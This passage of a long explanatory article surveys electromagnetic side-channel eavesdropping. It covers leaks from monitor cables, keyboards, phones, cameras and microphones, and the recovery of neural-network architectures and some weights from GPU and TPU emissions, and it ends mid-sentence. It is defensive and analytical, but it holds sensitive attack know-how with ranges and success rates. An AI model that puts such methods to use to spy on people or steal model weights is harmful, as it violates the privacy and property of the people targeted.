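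Fast cables usually carry each signal on a pair of wires, and the voltage on one rises as the other falls. If the two were perfectly matched, their fields would cancel at a distance. But if the pulses on one wire lag slightly, each change of voltage leaves a short remainder,

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − *εT*),

where *p* is the shape of a single bit's pulse, *T* is its duration and *ε* is the lag as a fraction of *T*. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, illustrate the leak from a video cable with an *ε* of 0.002. At the speed of an ordinary monitor connection, that is just over a picosecond, or about 0.3 mm of extra wire. Manufacturers can hardly avoid mismatches that small.

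Within roughly a sixth of a wavelength of a small source (16 centimetres at 300 MHz), the field falls by a factor of about eight each time the distance doubles. Further out, the radio wave dominates, and its strength only halves with each doubling. An experiment with a probe touching the device is therefore a poor guide to what an antenna would pick up across the street.

### Why a screen is easier to read than its signal is strong

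The computer sends the whole picture to the screen again and again, commonly 60 times a second, even if nobody has touched the keyboard. It sends the pixels one row at a time, from top to bottom. A display of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels actually takes up 2,200 by 1,125 positions in each frame, because the video standard leaves gaps after each row and each frame in which no picture travels. The number of positions per second is

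2,200 × 1,125 × 60 = 148,500,000,

so the pixel clock, the rate at which the cable carries pixels, is 148.5 MHz. Each pixel lasts 6.7 nanoseconds. HDMI, the most familiar kind of digital monitor cable, uses ten bits for each of a pixel's three colours, so each colour's pair of wires carries 1.485 billion bits a second.

Neighbouring pixels are usually the same colour, so the pattern on the cable nearly repeats with every pixel. A pattern that repeats 148.5 million times a second concentrates its energy at 148.5 MHz and at whole multiples of that frequency, called harmonics (297 MHz, 445.5 MHz, 594 MHz and so on). The pattern changes where the picture does, such as at the edge of a letter, and this spreads some energy to either side of each harmonic. Each harmonic therefore carries a partial copy of the picture. An eavesdropper needs only one of them and can choose whichever has the least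 interference from broadcasts and mobile phones.

The repetition also lets a receiver reduce noise. If it adds up *N* frames of an unchanged page, the picture becomes *N* times as strong. Random noise raises the signal in some frames and lowers it in others, so the noise grows only by about √*N*. The ratio of picture to noise therefore improves by √*N*, or a factor of 4 (12 dB) for 16 frames. For a page that stays still for a minute at 60 frames a second, the improvement would be a factor of 60, or about 36 dB.

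In practice the gain from averaging is smaller, because the frames have to line up almost perfectly. In Kuhn (2004), *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, the receiver had to match the screen's frame rate to within one part in ten million. Twelve frames from the laptop in that study lasted as long as eight million pixels, so an error that size would have shifted the last frame by nearly a pixel. Averaging also removes less of the interference that isn't random, such as the signal from a neighbouring monitor with almost the same frame rate. And it works only on signals that repeat. People type a password or say a sentence only once, so an eavesdropper needs a clear enough signal from the keyboard or microphone the first time.

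### The cipher machine on Varick Street

Eavesdropping on stray electrical signals is older than computers. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* gives the example of First World War armies listening to enemy field telephones that used the ground as their return wire. The problem later named TEMPEST was discovered in 1943, according to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency. A Bell Laboratories researcher was testing a mixer, a machine that the American army and navy used to encrypt teleprinter messages with a one-time tape. Each time the machine advanced a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. After studying the spikes, the researcher could read the message that the machine was encrypting.

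No one can break a one-time tape cipher by mathematics if the tape's characters are random and nobody uses the tape twice. The spikes bypassed the cipher because the machine had to handle the original message to encrypt it. A modern laptop has the same weakness because it has to send a readable picture to its screen, even if it encrypts its files and network traffic.

The army's Signal Corps doubted that such small signals mattered outside a laboratory, and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 24 metres across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered around 75% of the text. The equipment was an easy target by modern standards, because a teleprinter handles only a few characters a second.

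Bell proposed shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal wires, and masking its emissions with other signals. The first modified mixer was so thoroughly enclosed that it overheated and was difficult to repair. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone around their communications centres, about 30 metres across. After the war almost everyone forgot about the problem. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it in the same model of mixer, and reported reading plain text about 400 metres down the signal line.

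Filters on the wires dealt fairly well with that path, but not with the radio waves. A new policy required stations to control the area within 200 feet (61 metres) in all directions, to run at least ten teleprinters at the same time, or to get a waiver. NSA admits that the distance was arbitrary, based on the largest zone most stations could maintain rather than the range at which interception stopped working.

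The agency then examined every other cipher machine, and all of them radiated. In one attempted fix, engineers made all of a teleprinter's relays switch at once, so that each character produced one large spike rather than five small ones. But the spike's height still depended on the character, so analysts could read the characters quickly.

### From television sets to flat panels

In 1985, Van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory, showed that an ordinary black-and-white television was nearly enough to read a computer screen by radio. Companies had generally assumed that only a government with specialised equipment could do this. The cathode-ray screens of the time amplified the video signal to several hundred volts, and its harmonics closely resembled a television broadcast. The leaked signal lacked only the timing pulses that keep a television picture steady, and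 a device costing about $15 could supply them.

Van Eck obtained a clear picture from about 50 metres away for terminals in plastic cases and about 10 metres for those in metal cases. All the terminals met the proposed limits on radio interference. Those limits exist to protect radio and television reception, so a device that meets them may still leak readable text.

The one-kilometre range that people more often quote from this work is an estimate. In open air, the signal weakens by 26 dB between 50 metres and a kilometre. Van Eck expected to recover about 10 dB with a better antenna and, at best, 3 dB from nearby reflecting objects. The other 13 dB would have had to come from tuning between the television channels, where the terminals radiated most strongly. In February 1985, in a demonstration with the BBC, van Eck's team also picked up screens in London buildings from a van with a ten-metre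 mast. Many people watched, but nobody asked what the team was doing. The published account doesn't give the distance.

Flat panels also leak, even though they use low voltages and have no electron beam. In Kuhn's experiments, the main source was the cable that joined the panel to the rest of the computer. The laptop had an 800 by 600 screen, and eight pairs of wires, each about 30 centimetres long, ran through its hinge. A single frame received three metres away contained readable text.

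Kuhn then moved the antenna to another office about ten metres away, behind two other offices and three plasterboard walls. After the receiver averaged 12 frames, or 160 milliseconds of signal, a terminal window full of text was easy to read. The building had no shielding, and more than a hundred other computers were running in it. The signal was 18 dB weaker than at three metres, with about 10 dB lost to distance and only 2 or 3 dB to each wall.

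This is the best evidence here that an eavesdropper could read a page of code through office walls. Averaging more frames might make a still page readable from further away. Moving from ten metres to 50 would weaken the signal by another 14 dB. Averaging 25 times as many frames would make up for that, and would take only four seconds at 75 frames a second. The 50-metre range is a calculation rather than a measurement, and thicker walls, reflections and other screens would all reduce it. Kuhn also used a receiver built for TEMPEST testing, and the laptop is now very old.

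The choice of colours greatly affected the strength of the radio signal, which depended on the bit pattern that encoded each colour rather than on its brightness. Two colours that look different on the screen could therefore emit nearly the same signal. This means software can help protect a display by using suitable colours and fonts.

### Reading HDMI with a neural network

The equipment has since become much cheaper. A software-defined radio is a general-purpose receiver that sends its measurements to a computer, where software does most of what once required special circuits. Fernández and colleagues used a mid-priced one that takes 50 million samples a second. For a 1,920 by 1,080 display, each sample blends about 30 bits of each colour, so no software could recover the original bits individually. Receivers with a bandwidth of several gigahertz might be able to, but they cost more than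 $25,000 and pick up far more interference.

To solve this, they had a neural network estimate which picture most probably produced the signal. They trained and tested it on about 3,500 pairs of original and intercepted images, roughly 1,300 of them real recordings and the rest simulations. The screens showed web pages, shopping sites and research papers. To measure accuracy, they ran text-recognition software on the original and recovered pictures and counted the characters that differed.

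| Method, tested on real recordings | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Earlier software without a neural network | 92% |
| Network trained only on simulations | 49% to 55% |
| Network trained on real recordings, using signal strength alone | 44% |
| Network trained on real recordings, using strength and phase | 35% |
| Network trained on simulations, then real recordings | 30% |

Ordinary prose is often still readable when 30% of its characters are wrong, because a reader can guess the missing letters. Characters in code are harder to guess. If errors were independent, a ten-character variable name would survive intact only 3% of the time, and a four-character setting such as "3e-4" about 24% of the time. But errors cluster in small print, so headings and other large text come out much better than these figures imply, and small print comes out worse. Symbols such as τ and π often came out wrong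 because the training images contained few of them. A page of equations would probably lose much of its meaning, though an eavesdropper who trained on mathematical papers would probably do better.

The network's accuracy also depended on the monitor's settings. It had learned from a screen of 1,600 by 900 pixels, and got about 27% of characters wrong in an example that used a different harmonic. In another example, where the resolution also differed, it got 50% wrong. However, simulations can reduce the number of real recordings needed for retraining. A network trained first on simulated recordings reached the 35% error rate with only a tenth of the real ones.

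Fernández and colleagues put the antenna "somewhat close to the cable" and did not try to establish a maximum range, so their work shows only how much text a network can recover from a usable signal. The realistic cases they describe are an antenna hidden near the monitor cable, or an eavesdropper just behind the wall the monitor stands against. In either case, the eavesdropper would probably get the gist of a page of code but not a copy that runs. Their results apply to HDMI up to version 2.0 and to the older DVI standard. DisplayPort, which many office monitors use, scrambles its data before sending it, so these figures do not directly apply to it.

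### Keyboards, phones and cameras

A keyboard produces much less data than a screen, but that data may be worth more to a hacker because it includes passwords. In *Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations of Wired and Wireless Keyboards* (2009), Martin Vuagnoux and Sylvain Pasini of the Swiss university EPFL tested 12 models bought between 2001 and 2008. All of them leaked in at least one of four ways. In the best case, they recovered 95% of keystrokes at up to 20 metres, even through walls.

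That case involved a keyboard with a PS/2 connector, which sends the code for each key down its cable as a slow, distinctive series of pulses. Another of the four methods relies on the way a keyboard's chip continually checks the rows and columns of keys. It also works on some newer designs, but it only narrows each keystroke down to a group of keys. An eavesdropper who identifies each key with 95% accuracy would capture almost all of any typed code, and would get a 12-character password right on the first attempt about 54% of the time. PS/2 keyboards have nearly disappeared from offices, so 20 metres is a poor guide to the risk from a current laptop.

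Phones leak far less. Liu, Samwel and colleagues (2021), in *Screen Gleaning*, held a magnetic probe less than a centimetre from an iPhone 6s and picked up the signal in the ribbon cable behind its screen. A person usually couldn't read the resulting picture, but a neural network trained to recognise digits identified 89.8% of them correctly. It got all six digits of a security code right in 50.5% of attempts, and at least four in 99%.

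A magazine between the probe and the phone could spoil the attack. With 70 pages in between, accuracy on an iPhone 6 fell from over 40% to 14%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On an Honor 6X, which leaked more, accuracy was still 66% through 200 pages. Liu and colleagues knew where the digits would appear and how large they would be, so the result does not extend to a page of code. Outside the laboratory, an attacker could use this method to steal login codes from a phone that someone habitually puts down on the same spot.

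More recent attacks target what a person writes or types on a touchscreen. In *Capacitive Touchscreens at Risk* (2025), a probe hidden under the table or in a nearby bag picks up the touchscreen's signals, and software reconstructs the finger's path from them. The method identified 77% of handwritten characters. A later paper with the same main title, *Capacitive Touchscreens at Risk* (2026), covers PIN codes and typing on the on-screen keyboard. The 2025 method recovers the shape of the writing, so it might in principle capture an equation, but at 77% accuracy it would get a line of ten symbols entirely right only about 7% of the time. Both methods need a probe close to the phone.

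In a camera, a cable carries the picture from the image sensor to the processor, pixel by pixel and row by row, just as a cable carries it to a screen. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *EM Eye* that the camera's cable was the main source of the leak. They tested 12 commercial devices and four development boards. They could receive emissions from smartphone cameras up to 30 centimetres away, and from dashboard and home security cameras up to five metres away, including through doors and walls. In slides presenting the work, Long (2024) put the price of commercial receivers at $30 to $2,000.

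If a camera in an AI laboratory faces a whiteboard, an eavesdropper in the next room might well learn who was at a meeting, but would be much less likely to copy what was on the board. The direct reconstructions had no colour, wrong shades of grey and a lot of noise. A neural network then removed most of these distortions and added plausible colours. People and objects are large enough to remain recognisable after this process, but a subscript in an equation is only a few pixels wide, and a network trained to produce convincing pictures may replace it with a convincing but incorrect one.

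### Microphones that broadcast what they hear

A laptop's microphone turns speech into a clean electrical signal, whereas lasers and radar must recover speech from objects that vibrate poorly. In *Sound of Interference*, Onishi, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2025) showed that the microphone's signal leaks too. They did not use malicious software or alter the laptop.

These microphones contain a tiny membrane on a silicon chip. The chip converts the membrane's movement into a very fast stream of single bits, in which a higher proportion of ones means a higher sound pressure. This method is called pulse-density modulation. The clock that times the bits runs at 3.072 MHz in an example from the manufacturer STMicroelectronics. The stream travels along a wire to the laptop's main electronics. According to the University of Florida's account of the research (2025), the long wires in laptops act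 as antennas.

The sharp edges of the pulses produce harmonics of the clock. As the density of ones changes with the sound, the frequency of the leak near each harmonic shifts slightly up and down. FM radio stations transmit music the same way, so a standard FM receiver can turn the leak back into audio. Speech also needs a far narrower band of frequencies than a picture. A receiver with a bandwidth of 50 kHz takes in a thousandth of the noise power of one with a bandwidth of 50 MHz. This 30 dB advantage helps make up for the fact that speech, unlike a picture on a screen, does not repeat.

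The tests used recordings of digits and of the Harvard Sentences, a standard collection of short everyday sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks."

| Position of the antenna | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the back of a ThinkPad T480, speech at 64 dB | Sentences | 2.6% to 4.6% of words wrong, depending on the recogniser |
| Loop antenna at 15 to 25 cm, behind a plaster wall about 15 cm thick | Sentences | 6.5% of words wrong |
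| Directional antenna in the next room, 1 m | Classifying recordings of digits | 96.0% correct |
| Directional antenna in the next room, 2 m | Classifying recordings of digits | 91.6% correct |
| Up to 2 m, with a 25 cm concrete wall | Recognising spoken digits | up to 94.2% correct |

The result that attracted most attention, 94.2% accuracy through concrete, was for recognising spoken digits. Onishi and colleagues first adapted their recogniser to audio recovered from the leak, and it had only ten words to choose from. Their published *Sound of Interference* test files include sentences recorded at close range and behind the plaster wall, but only digits for the longer distances and the concrete wall. The experiment therefore shows that information gets through concrete, but not that an eavesdropper behind it could follow a discussion. Even the accuracy on digits fell sharply beyond four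 metres.

The *Sound of Interference* abstract gives 14% as the maximum overall error rate for transcription, while the project's website gives it as the minimum. Neither description fits all the results, which range from 2.6% with the probe on the laptop to as much as 19% for other laptops that performed well.

Even so, the close-range results are much better than those from radar. If errors are independent, all five words of "twenty tokens for each parameter" would come through about 71% of the time at a word error rate of 6.5%, compared with about 13% at the 34% error rate of the best radar transcription. Speech recognisers from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI transcribed the sentences without special training on radio leaks. The method recovers speech, so it would reveal a page of code or equations only if someone read it aloud.

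Loudness also matters. When Onishi and colleagues lowered the speech from 64 dB to 58 dB, both within the range of normal conversation, the quality of the recovered speech fell markedly beyond about 10 centimetres. The practical threat is therefore much more an antenna under a meeting table, or across a thin wall from someone's desk, than a van in the street. A cheap copper-tape antenna worked about as well as the loop, and the University of Florida puts the cost of the equipment at about $100. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research at Florida, said in *UF, Japanese researchers discover security risk in common microphones* (Wilkinson, 2025) that average users have no reason to worry but that high-level conversations may be vulnerable.

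The weakness is common but not universal. Onishi and colleagues tested five separate microphones, from makers including Knowles, STMicroelectronics and TDK, and found it in several finished products:

| Device | Digits recognised | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPad L580 and ASUS Chromebook laptops | over 98% | up to 19% of words wrong |
| Google Home speaker and an unnamed laptop | at least 90.3% | more words wrong than for the other laptops |
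| Jabra Evolve2 40 SE headset | 10% | every word wrong |

The recognisers did no better than guessing on audio from the Jabra headset. The audio still scored 0.55 on an intelligibility scale that runs to 1, so the headset was leaking something. The names of two devices are missing from the published data, in line with the custom of giving manufacturers time to respond.

A microphone leaks in this way only while it is running, but people do not always know when it is on. The University of Florida notes that applications in a web browser can switch it on. *TickTock* (2022) used the leak defensively, detecting the radio noise of a microphone's clock to tell when a laptop was recording, and it worked on 27 of 30 laptops.

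Onishi and colleagues found that lowering the laptop's audio sampling rate barely helped, since digit recognition was still 96% at 8,000 samples a second. They prefer to vary the microphone's clock at random. An FM receiver cannot distinguish these variations from sound, so they mask the speech. Variations of 1% cut the intelligibility of the leaked speech from 0.73 to 0.05, while the intelligibility of the microphone's own recording stayed at about 0.98.

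STMicroelectronics replied that the researchers had tested an old part that it was already withdrawing, according to eeNews Europe's *AI attack picks up voices from MEMS microphones*. It also acknowledged that all digital microphones of this type behave the same way, and said that shielding the wire would be enough. Onishi and colleagues found that shielding did not stop the leak completely. The disagreement matters little to a laboratory for now, because both remedies require hardware changes and neither protects a laptop already in use.

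Passive listening of this kind has a short range because the device supplies all the power. In *Injected and Leaked* (Yan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the eavesdropper supplies it instead, by transmitting a radio signal at a headset during a video call. Components in the headset respond unevenly to the combined signals, so the radio wave that comes back carries the call's audio. The attack still worked with the headphones playing at 65 dB, and switching on other office equipment changed the signal-to-noise ratio by only 2.2 dB at 50 centimetres. It would recover speech from a call but not the contents of a screen. The attack also requires a transmitter, which gives the office's owner a signal to detect that passive listening does not.

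## Can the hardware that trains and runs models give away their design?

The chips that train and run AI models also leak information, because their power draw and radio noise change with the operations they perform. Researchers have used these changes to work out a small model's architecture (the types, sizes and order of its layers) from several metres away. They have recovered only small numbers of weights, almost always with a probe right beside the chip. Most of a training method hardly affects the emissions. All of these experiments measured one chip running a finished model, whereas a frontier laboratory trains its models on many thousands of chips at once.

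### How a chip's noise follows its work

Flipping a bit takes a pulse of current, so an operation that flips many bits draws more power than one that flips few. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work, runs a neural network layer by layer. For each layer, it fetches data from memory, does the arithmetic and waits for all its parts to finish. The current it draws rises and falls with these stages.

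The card's memory also runs on a clock, which radiates at its own frequency. Memory activity changes the strength of this radiation, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its signal to carry music. The result is roughly

*s*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) cos(2π*ft*),

where *f* is the clock frequency and *a*(*t*) follows the memory activity. A receiver can discard the fast cosine and keep *a*(*t*), which changes slowly enough for inexpensive equipment to record.

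*CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) found that each type of layer gives *a*(*t*) a recognisable shape. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, produces a burst of memory traffic, then an arc, then a gap. A dense layer, which connects every input to every output, produces a much more even signal.

How long a layer lasts in the recording depends on how many filters it has. For one input size and filter size, a layer with 32 filters lasted about 14,200 samples, one with 64 lasted 27,500, and one with 128 lasted 52,800. An observer who has timed such layers on a similar card can therefore estimate the number of filters. Designers usually choose from a short list of sizes, so the estimate only has to be accurate enough to tell 64 from 128.

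The observer learns the order of the layers from the order in which they run. Some layers are too brief to see, so the observer has to infer them from their neighbours. For example, if a layer takes half as long as the one before it, a pooling layer between them has probably shrunk the image.

Graphics cards vary their clock frequency slightly, which spreads the radio energy over a wider band and helps them meet limits on interference. Liang and colleagues learned the pattern of variation from their own card and reversed it. Like van Eck's terminals, the cards leaked information despite meeting interference limits.

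### Recovering an architecture

The first experiments targeted microcontrollers, the very simple chips found in household appliances. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the number of layers and neurons in small networks, along with their weights and activation functions (the simple formulas that neurons apply to the weighted sum of their inputs). In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia (2021) targeted GPUs with a $3 magnetic sensor on the card's power cable. The magnetic field around the cable follows the current, and measuring it during a single query was enough to reveal the model's layers in detail.

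The most accurate method needs the most access. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) studied the Edge TPU, a Google chip that runs models in small devices. For each layer, they ran many candidates on the device and kept the one whose signal best matched the recording of the target model. Working one layer at a time keeps the search manageable, because five types of layer can form about 10⁷⁰ different 100-layer networks. According to NC State, Kurian's university, an attacker would need to know the type of device, have access to it while it runs the model, and have a second device with the same specifications.

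In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked without physical contact. They trained a neural network to infer a model's architecture from a GPU's radio noise. Most of the training data were memory logs from their own GPUs, because logs are much easier to collect and label than radio recordings. They then tested the network on 260 architectures that were not in its training data. The recordings averaged 0.12 seconds, and the receiver fitted in a backpack.

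| Experiment | Chip | Position of the sensor | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Four Nvidia graphics cards | On the power cable | Size of the model's input | Detailed layer structure |
| Liang and colleagues | Nvidia RTX 2080 | 2 m, also through a 16 cm drywall partition | A similar card | Main layers identified by eye; no success rate |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | On the chip, with the heat sink off | Ability to run other models on the device | 99.91% accuracy on layer settings |
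| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer Nvidia cards | 1 m | Practice data, preferably from the same type of card | Right layer type 97.6% of the time; 94.0% of layer settings right |

The 97.6% figure makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because it is a share of the recording's time and long layers count for more than short ones. When Xiao and colleagues compared the lists of layers instead, the reconstruction needed about 14 corrections for every 100 layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, it needed 20.

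In tests on one of the cards, accuracy in identifying layer types stayed at about 96% through a wall of wood, glass or concrete. Distance reduced it much more, to 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. A preliminary trial with a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres. Training the method on a different generation of card from the target's lowered accuracy to 70.5% on average, so knowing the target's hardware helps an eavesdropper a lot.

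Language models may be easier targets in one respect, because they usually repeat the same block of layers dozens of times. An observer can compare the repetitions and correct many of the errors. Xiao and colleagues tested variants of BERT, an early language model, and needed about nine corrections per 100 layers.

New designs are much harder to recover. The method recognises only layer types and settings that were in its training data, and Xiao and colleagues give filters with an even width as an example of what it would have difficulty recognising. A laboratory's rivals already know the standard layers and would most like to learn about unpublished ones. The emissions might reveal how long a new layer takes to run and how much memory it uses, but that would only hint at its design.

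### Recovering weights

A model's architecture determines how long each operation takes, but its weights affect only which bits flip during the operation. To recover weights, an attacker has to detect differences of a few bits while thousands of other operations are running.

The usual method is to guess and check. A chip computes a layer's output by adding up products of weights and inputs, so the running total after step *j* is

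*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is a weight and *x*ⱼ an input. When the new total overwrites the old one, the current depends on how many bits differ between them. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total tries every plausible value of *w*ⱼ. For each value, they predict the number of flipped bits for many different inputs and compare the predictions with the measurements. The correct value should give the highest correlation, and the attacker can then move on to the next weight.

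The correlation, *ρ*, is tiny, and the number of recordings an attacker needs grows roughly as 1/*ρ*². If the signal is ten times weaker against the same noise, they need about a hundred times as many recordings.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the first recovery of weights from a GPU in this way. The researchers used two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, and already knew the model's architecture. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tensor cores, the specialised matrix circuits that large models rely on, and also tried it from a distance.

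| Experiment | Chip and position of the sensor | Recordings | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, probe on the board | Up to 20 million, over 10 days | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, probe on the board | Up to 3 million, in about a day | 316 parameters from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, probe at the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
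| *Kraken* | Nvidia RTX 4090, antenna 1 m away behind glass | 2 million | One of the three weights attempted |

The result in the last row is more limited than "weights recovered from a metre away" suggests. *Kraken* tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, and assumed that the seven weights next to it were already known. That left 5,106 possible values for each weight. The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is much better than chance, so the radio noise carries information about the weights. But *Kraken* says that exploiting it is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would stop it.

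Extracting a whole model takes much more work. In *BarraCUDA*, the analysis took five or six minutes per weight once the recordings were ready. At six minutes each, a million weights would take one computer 11 years, and a trillion would take 11 million years. An attacker could divide the work among many computers, and better methods will shorten it. *BarraCUDA* suggests that a wealthy company or a state could extract its entire test model, an image classifier with a few million weights, but frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger.

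Models adapted from public ones are more exposed. Many companies take a public model and train a small set of additional weights. A thief can download the public model, so they only need to extract the additional weights. This doesn't work against a laboratory that trains its own models from scratch.

### From one chip to thousands

Specialists on small devices tend to treat data centres as a different problem. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who attacked the same Google chip as Kurian and colleagues, write that physical access allows attacks "that are not feasible in cloud or data center environments." Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the nonprofit Atlas Computing, is more cautious. He says in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* that anyone using a server without physical security should assume its model's architecture can leak. These views are compatible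 if the data centre keeps strangers away from its machines.

Whether the signals from thousands of chips mask one another depends on how the chips divide the work. In one common arrangement, many groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different text. The groups go through the same layers at nearly the same time. If they stay in step to within a fraction of a millisecond, their signals could reinforce each other and help an observer work out the architecture. In another arrangement, different chips run different layers at the same time, and a distant antenna would receive a mixture of their signals. Large training runs usually combine several such arrangements. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the chips' signals, but leave this to future work.

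For an attacker trying to steal the weights, signals from the other chips are almost entirely noise. If an antenna picks up equally strong signals from 1,000 chips and only one is doing the calculation of interest, the noise power is about 1,000 times greater, so the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many recordings. The two million recordings in the *Kraken* experiment would become two billion, which would take more than 60 years to collect at one per second.

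Training makes this harder still, because the weights change at every step, so an attacker can't collect millions of recordings of the same weights. A finished model is more exposed, since its weights may stay fixed for months while it serves users. The architecture stays the same during training, and the chips go through its layers at every step, so an observer could average recordings of many steps, as with a still page on a screen. The experiments above didn't test this, since they all recorded models in use.

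Distance and construction help the defender. A listener 100 metres from the nearest rack is 20 times as far away as Xiao and colleagues were at five metres, which weakens the signal by another 26 dB. A data centre would weaken it further, because the chips are usually in metal servers inside metal racks, often in a building with metal cladding. The long-range tests used consumer graphics cards with at most an ordinary wall or a pane of glass in the way. A contractor could avoid most of these losses by planting a bug inside a rack.

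A site's electricity use may also leak information. When thousands of chips work in sync, the whole site's power draw can rise and fall with each training step. Someone measuring it might learn how long a step takes and when the run stopped or restarted. They probably couldn't make out individual layers of the model, because power supplies store energy and smooth out rapid changes.

These experiments apply more directly to offices than to data centres. Researchers often try new ideas in small models before using them in large ones. A researcher doing this on a desktop computer beside a shared wall has a set-up very close to the one Xiao and colleagues tested, which had a single consumer card, a small model and a few metres between the card and the antenna.

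### Gladstone AI's redacted warning

The most alarming public assessment of data centres comes from Gladstone AI, an American company that works on AI and national security. Its April 2025 report covers how the United States might protect a project to build superintelligence. Gladstone acknowledges the usual argument that emanations carry too little data for an attacker to steal a model's weights, though they might reveal decryption keys. But it says this kind of eavesdropping technology "may be far more advanced than is widely recognized."

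Several redacted lines precede the conclusion that some hostile states could plausibly take weights directly through emanations or other side channels, "under certain conditions." The public version does not give the conditions, range or data rate.

The only supporting evidence that readers can see is in a footnote. It describes a live demonstration, watched by Gladstone's team, in which someone reconstructed a small model's architecture from the power consumption of the hardware running it. The demonstration was similar to what Maia had already published, and it did not involve recovering weights or listening from a distance. Other support comes from interviews with unnamed people, including former intelligence operatives. Some of them told Gladstone that even the optical fibres between data centres are highly vulnerable to states, again without public details.

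Gladstone could still be right. Four decades passed between the secret discovery on Bell's mixer and van Eck's public demonstration, so secret methods have been far ahead of published ones before. Such an attack is also conceivable because a model in use reads the same weights from memory repeatedly, and repetition makes a weak signal recoverable. But there is an enormous gap between recovering a few weights from one chip and recovering a complete frontier model, and outsiders cannot judge how much of it the redacted evidence covers.

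Gladstone recommends shielding, controlled zones around sensitive areas, fibre instead of copper cables and a minimum distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment. It argues that builders have to include these measures in the original design, because they can't bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard. It therefore advises them to work with intelligence agencies from the start. Even owners who doubt the claim about weights have reason to plan shielding early, because it is much easier to install in an empty building than in one full of running machines.

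### Why a key is an easier target than a model

An encryption key is far shorter than a model's weights and easier to extract by guessing and checking. The common cipher AES handles its key in bytes, each with 256 possible values. An attacker who can test the 32 bytes of a 256-bit key separately needs to compare only about 8,000 guesses with the recordings. In *BarraCUDA*, a single 16-bit weight had about 35,000 candidates. Horvath and colleagues cite the large number of parameters as one reason their task was harder than attacking a cipher.

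A key has to be exactly right, whereas a model can work well with slightly wrong weights. But the attacker can check a guessed key by trying to decrypt something with it. If 20 bits remain uncertain, a computer can try all of the roughly one million combinations very quickly.

Defenders also have more experience with keys. Researchers demonstrated these attacks on smart cards in the 1990s, and designers have since learned to split a key into random parts or shuffle the order of operations so that the signal no longer matches the attacker's predictions. A laboratory can also change a key before an attacker collects enough recordings of it. A stolen key is useless without the encrypted file, which the thief still needs a hacker or an insider to obtain.

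### Why an architecture is only part of a recipe

Xiao and colleagues tested their reconstructed architectures by training them. They rebuilt four image-recognition networks, and each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. But they used the same training data, number of passes through it and training settings as the originals. A real eavesdropper would have to find these out in some other way.

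For a frontier model, the rest of the recipe includes how the developers chose, cleaned and ordered the data, how they set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and what they did after the main training run. Most of this barely affects the timing of the chips' work. If two runs use the same architecture and batch size, but one has better data and a lower learning rate, the chips still perform the same operations in the same order. The recordings would look almost identical, even if one model turned out far better.

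A few design choices do show up in timing. *Kraken* used the radio signal to count the tokens a language model had generated, and found that larger batches took longer. Such leaks could help expose a finding like the one in the imagined office of 2022, about how much text to use for a model of a given size. A standard transformer with *L* layers of width *d* has about 12*Ld*² parameters, so 80 layers of width 8,192 give about 64 billion. An observer who also learned the number of training steps and the number of tokens in each could calculate the training tokens per parameter. A ratio close to twenty would give away the rule, but the observer would have to follow the run for weeks, while a researcher could state the rule in seconds.

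## Why are offices in dense cities harder to protect?

How much an eavesdropper can recover depends on how close they can get and how long they can stay there. In most of the published experiments, the sensor was within about ten metres of its target, and nobody tried to remove it. A real eavesdropper needs to keep a sensor that close, undisturbed, for weeks, because a secret that takes twenty seconds to say may come up only once. Dense cities have many places where this is possible, and a company has no right to search most of them.

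### Inspectable space

The area an owner can treat as safe is officially called inspectable space. *Inspectable space*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, defines it as the three-dimensional space around sensitive equipment where either TEMPEST eavesdropping "is not considered practical" or someone has the legal authority to find and remove an eavesdropper's equipment. The US Air Force's *Emission Security* (2005) sets the goal of containing revealing emanations within this space. The equipment may radiate, as long as the signal is too weak to use at the edge of the space.

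A fenced field beside a laboratory meets the definition even if the signal there is strong, because guards can search the field. A flat two kilometres away probably meets it too, because the signal there is too weak to use. Another company's office across a partition meets neither condition, because the laboratory's guards can't search it and the signal there may be strong.

A tenant's authority normally ends at the boundaries of the leased space, including its floor and ceiling. A laboratory that rents one storey of a tower may therefore have an inspectable space only three or four metres high. Xiao and colleagues identified the layers of a model from further away than this height. The police can act in the street outside, but a private company would first have to persuade them that something was wrong.

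### What distance is worth

At more than a few metres from most electronics, the strength of the radio field is inversely proportional to distance. Moving the nearest listener from a distance *d*₁ to a distance *d*₂ therefore weakens the signal by

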